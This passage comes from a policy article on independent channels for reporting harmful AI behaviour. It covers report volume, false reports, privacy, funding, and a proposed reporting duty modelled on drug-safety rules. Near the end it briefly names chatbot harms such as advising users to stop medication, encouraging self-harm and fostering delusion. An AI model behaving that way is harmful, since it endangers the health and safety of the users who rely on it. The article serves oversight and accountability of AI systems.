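### Volume, false reports, privacy and money

A popular open channel could quickly receive more reports than its staff could read. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) that a flood of minor issues is a main challenge for FLARE-AI. The maintainers of curl, a program that moves data between computers, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 because so many were worthless and AI-written. Software can sort and merge reports, as it did for the studies of Reddit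 and X, but someone still has to check the serious ones.

Anonymity also protects users who file false reports. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System once accepted a doctor's report that a flu shot had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, which he had filed to show that false reports could get in. Complaints planted by a rival company would be harder to spot. Channels could ask for a transcript or a link to the original conversation, and could publish separate counts of confirmed and unconfirmed reports. Letting the accused company reply in public, as SaferProducts.gov does, would also help.

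Asking for transcripts makes the privacy problem worse, because a report sent to six organisations leaves six copies of an intimate conversation. FLARE-AI's design includes a scan for personal data, and sends developers the full technical details but incident databases only the public information. The scan can find a phone number but, as with support tickets, the story may still identify the user.

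Independent reporting channels also need funding. In April 2025, the US government's contract with MITRE to run the CVE system, which security teams worldwide rely on, came within a day of expiring. NIST's existing database of software vulnerabilities fell thousands of entries behind in 2024. The House bill would also give NIST an AI database, but authorises no money for it. Funding from AI companies would make a channel more financially secure, but would give users reason to question its independence.

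### Reports that companies already have

Few people know that these channels exist. Longpre and colleagues found that many professional researchers of AI flaws were unaware of the reporting options, including those offered by OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC received about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT in nearly three years, while the Google-led study found roughly 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI in 18 months. The counts cover different products and periods, and many of the Reddit posts were routine grumbling, but people clearly complain on the sites they already use.

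Drug regulators rely on companies as well as patients to report side effects. A company that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect must report it to the US regulator within 15 days, however it found out. Under long-standing US guidance, companies should look for such reports on websites they sponsor, and under European guidance they should screen the digital media they manage. A drug company's moderator may delete a post about a side effect, for instance because it names a patient, but the company must still record the case and report it if it is serious enough.

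A similar duty for AI companies would separate moderation from reporting. The moderator who deleted the companion-app post could apply the rule on medical topics and also send the screenshot to a regulator or database, with the user's name removed. The user wouldn't have to know the channel existed.

A reportable drug case needs an identifiable patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and a bad reaction, so drug companies know roughly what to look for. AI has no equally clear test, and a duty to report anything harmful a chatbot said would cover an enormous number of posts. A workable reporting duty would have to start with a short list, such as advice to stop taking medication, encouragement of self-harm or signs of delusion. That list would have covered Brooks's email and the posts of people who thought they had awakened ChatGPT, but not the complaints that Claude Code had become worse at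 programming. The company would also decide which posts matched the list, so someone outside the company would need to check a sample of the posts it had removed.
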